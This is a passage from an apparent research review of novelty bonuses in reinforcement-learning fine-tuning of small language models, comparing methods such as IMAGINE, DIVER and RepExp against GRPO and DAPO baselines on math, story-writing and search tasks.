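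| ExTra, novelty bonus only | Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | Correct | +4.0 |
| DIVER | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO with DAPO's adjustment for unlikely tokens | Correct | +2.4 |
| IMAGINE, on Countdown-4 | Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | Wrong | +8.7 |
| IMAGINE, on Countdown-4 | Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | Wrong | +2.3 |
| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | Both | +2.7 |
| CDE's perplexity bonus, removed partway | Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | Both | +2.4 |

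Differences in the starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. The two Qwen3 models in the October test had already learned from larger models trained with reinforcement learning, and 300 steps of DAPO raised their accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.2 points. Such models have less room to improve, and further training could undo more of what they have already learned. CDE, by contrast, started from a base model.

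The closest comparison is ExTra, which also trained Qwen3-1.7B and gave its bonus only to correct answers, but used GRPO as its baseline. ExTra measures distance from other correct solutions to the same question, whereas the RND predictor learns from responses to all questions. ExTra also adds the bonus after standardizing the rewards, while the October test added it before.

As in the ticket example, adding a bonus before standardizing can make a correct answer less likely, and even a small bonus can do this when nearly every answer is correct. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are right and 14 of them earn a bonus of 0.2. With rewards of +1 and −1 for correctness, the group average is 1.05, so the correct answer without a bonus scores 1, which is below average. Nobody has tested whether adding the bonus after standardizing would have changed the October result.

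The direct bonus also had a constant weight throughout each run. Dai and colleagues likewise found no gain in average accuracy when they never reduced their perplexity bonus. The October test is therefore evidence against adding a constant-weight RND bonus before standardization, but weaker evidence about designs that reduce the bonus or add it later.

### How much depends on the baseline

IMAGINE shows how a weak baseline can make a bonus look better. On Countdown-4, GRPO reached 47.4% with IMAGINE, while DAPO reached 46.9% without any bonus and 49.2% with IMAGINE. Switching from GRPO to DAPO helped almost as much as adding the bonus to GRPO, and adding the bonus to DAPO helped only about a quarter as much.

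The novelty bonus in the October results would also have looked useful against a weaker baseline, plain GRPO. DAPO with the bonus scored more than a point above GRPO's 43.9% average on Qwen3-1.7B, even though the bonus made DAPO slightly worse. But a stronger baseline doesn't always shrink the gain, since MERCI added more to DAPO than to GRPO.

Ordinary training settings can matter as much as a bonus. Lee and colleagues gained 3.3 points by giving GRPO 32 rollouts per question instead of 8, which is more than most of the gains in the table, though the larger run used about four times as many tokens. A comparison is fair only if researchers have tuned the baseline's settings as carefully as the new method's.

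A matched comparison also has to account for training time. IMAGINE's networks are tiny, but training with it took 11% longer than GRPO on Countdown-4 and 20% longer on Countdown-34, probably because the responses were longer. A stricter test would give both methods the same training time.

Gao and colleagues report that IMAGINE improved performance on AIME 2024 by 22%. This is a relative increase. The score rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, which is only two more problems out of 30 (from 9 to 11).

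Gains tend to be smaller when other researchers repeat a method. The gains from Cheng, Huang and colleagues' entropy term shrank when Yeo and colleagues tested it. DIVER originally added 2.4 points, but its two versions added 0.4 and 1.5 points when Lee, Kim and colleagues used them to train a smaller model. The later tests used different models and perhaps less careful tuning, but they still give a useful idea of what to expect on a new model.

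### Which answers should earn the bonus

Gao and colleagues give IMAGINE's bonus only to wrong answers. They argue that a correct solution doesn't need more exploration and that a bonus could destabilize it. The total bonus also shrinks as the policy improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to reward. Most importantly, the bonus can provide a training signal on questions the policy always gets wrong.

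Punjwani and Goldblum argue for the opposite rule, which gives the bonus only to correct answers. That way, the bonus can never make a wrong answer more valuable than a right one, and training avoids the instability they saw when every answer could earn a bonus. But the rule doesn't help with a question until the policy has solved it once.

MERCI and CDE can reward incorrect answers as well as correct ones. The reasoning is that an unusual mistake deserves a smaller penalty than a familiar one, since the approach might still work on another attempt. Both methods cap the bonus, but the cap on CDE's perplexity bonus gives little protection when every answer in the group is wrong.

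Other experiments mostly suggest caution about giving bonuses to wrong answers. DIVER did much worse when only wrong answers earned its bonus, and RepExp did worse when groups with no correct answer earned one. IMAGINE may avoid some of these problems because its bonus is small and shrinks.

Differences between the tasks may also help explain why IMAGINE gained much more on Countdown-4 than on GSM8K. In Countdown-4, there are at most 7,680 ways to combine all four numbers with the four basic operations, even counting equivalent expressions separately, so trying an unfamiliar combination eliminates part of a limited search. A proof or a long calculation can go wrong in far more ways, so an unfamiliar mistake is less likely to bring the policy closer to a solution.

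The October test doesn't settle the dispute because it never restricted the bonus to wrong answers. DAPO also discards groups in which every answer is wrong, where IMAGINE's bonus should matter most. A fair test would use the same model, novelty measure and baseline, and change only which answers can earn the bonus.

### Tests in creative writing and web search

Two other research teams added a novelty bonus as a side experiment, so they are less likely to have tuned it to succeed. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. No verifier can check a story, so a frozen copy of the original model acted as judge and compared pairs of stories within each group of eight. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The judge started with one criterion and was given another every 100 training steps, up to 13.

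They then added RepExp's elliptical bonus for every story. In another run, they also added a "usefulness" bonus, which rewards a story if reading it helps the model predict the other stories. The first two columns show win rates against the original model, and the third is a score for meeting detailed writing requirements.

| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
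| No added bonus | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| With elliptical bonus | 60.0% | 48.9% | 82.2 |
| With both bonuses | 66.0% | 51.1% | 82.3 |

The elliptical bonus improved only the LechMazur score, by 1.3 points, although Motwani and colleagues write that such bonuses sometimes bring strong gains. In three runs that changed only the order of the criteria, win rates ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% on FictionBench and from 51.4% to 72.1% on Creative Writing V3. With the elliptical bonus, the win rate was far below this range on FictionBench and slightly below it on Creative Writing V3.

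The bonus was also unusually strong. If the judge ranks eight stories consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. The bonus had a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly a third as large. In the original RepExp experiments, when a group contained both right and wrong answers, the bonus could change advantages by only about 0.03, while the advantages had a standard deviation of 1. A weaker bonus might have done less damage. The poor result also fits the evidence that rewarding novelty is riskier with a learned judge than with a verifier.

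Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. On the hardest questions, the agent had to use what it found in one search to choose the next. An attempt received a bonus of 0.1 if it retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved, whether or not its answer was correct.

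With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77, the model trained with GRPO solved 81, and the model trained with the bonus solved 78. But a hardware problem stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The GRPO model had also solved 78 at step 850, so the bonus model's lower score could reflect its shorter training.

Zhai and colleagues suggest another reason why the bonus had little effect, which is that the original model's searches were already varied. It used 40 to 45 different sequences of searches in its 64 attempts at each question. Measuring this variety before training could help researchers predict when a bonus is likely to be useful.

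### What small models and a few benchmarks can establish

Experiments with small models can disprove general claims. The October results show that a novelty bonus doesn't always improve a good baseline, and the positive results for other methods show that a direct bonus isn't always harmful. Small experiments can also reveal problems caused by the calculation, such as reversed advantages, which can occur in a model of any size.

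These comparisons are much weaker evidence of how much a bonus would help a much larger model. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Countdown-34, IMAGINE added 0.7 points for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 5.4 for one with 1.5 billion and 4.2 for one with 3 billion. The smallest model solved almost nothing with or without the bonus, and the other two results don't show a clear trend.

Punjwani and Goldblum expect exploration to become more valuable as models master familiar methods and the remaining problems require unusual ones. This is plausible, but a stronger model may also find more unusual methods through ordinary sampling. Testing this would require repeating the comparison at several model sizes, on problems each model rarely solves.

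Mathematics benchmarks are also a favorable setting for bonuses, because a verifier can immediately reject most bad ideas. Success on them doesn't show that a bonus would work in writing or research, where checking is slower and less reliable. Unless researchers also test unrelated abilities, they can see a higher mathematics score and miss the kind of damage that appeared in the October experiment.

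IMAGINE's first author did that work at Kuaishou, a large Chinese video company, and some of the researchers behind the story-writing experiment work at Microsoft. But they tested their bonuses on open models with at most 7 billion parameters, so these experiments aren't evidence that companies use such bonuses to train their leading models.
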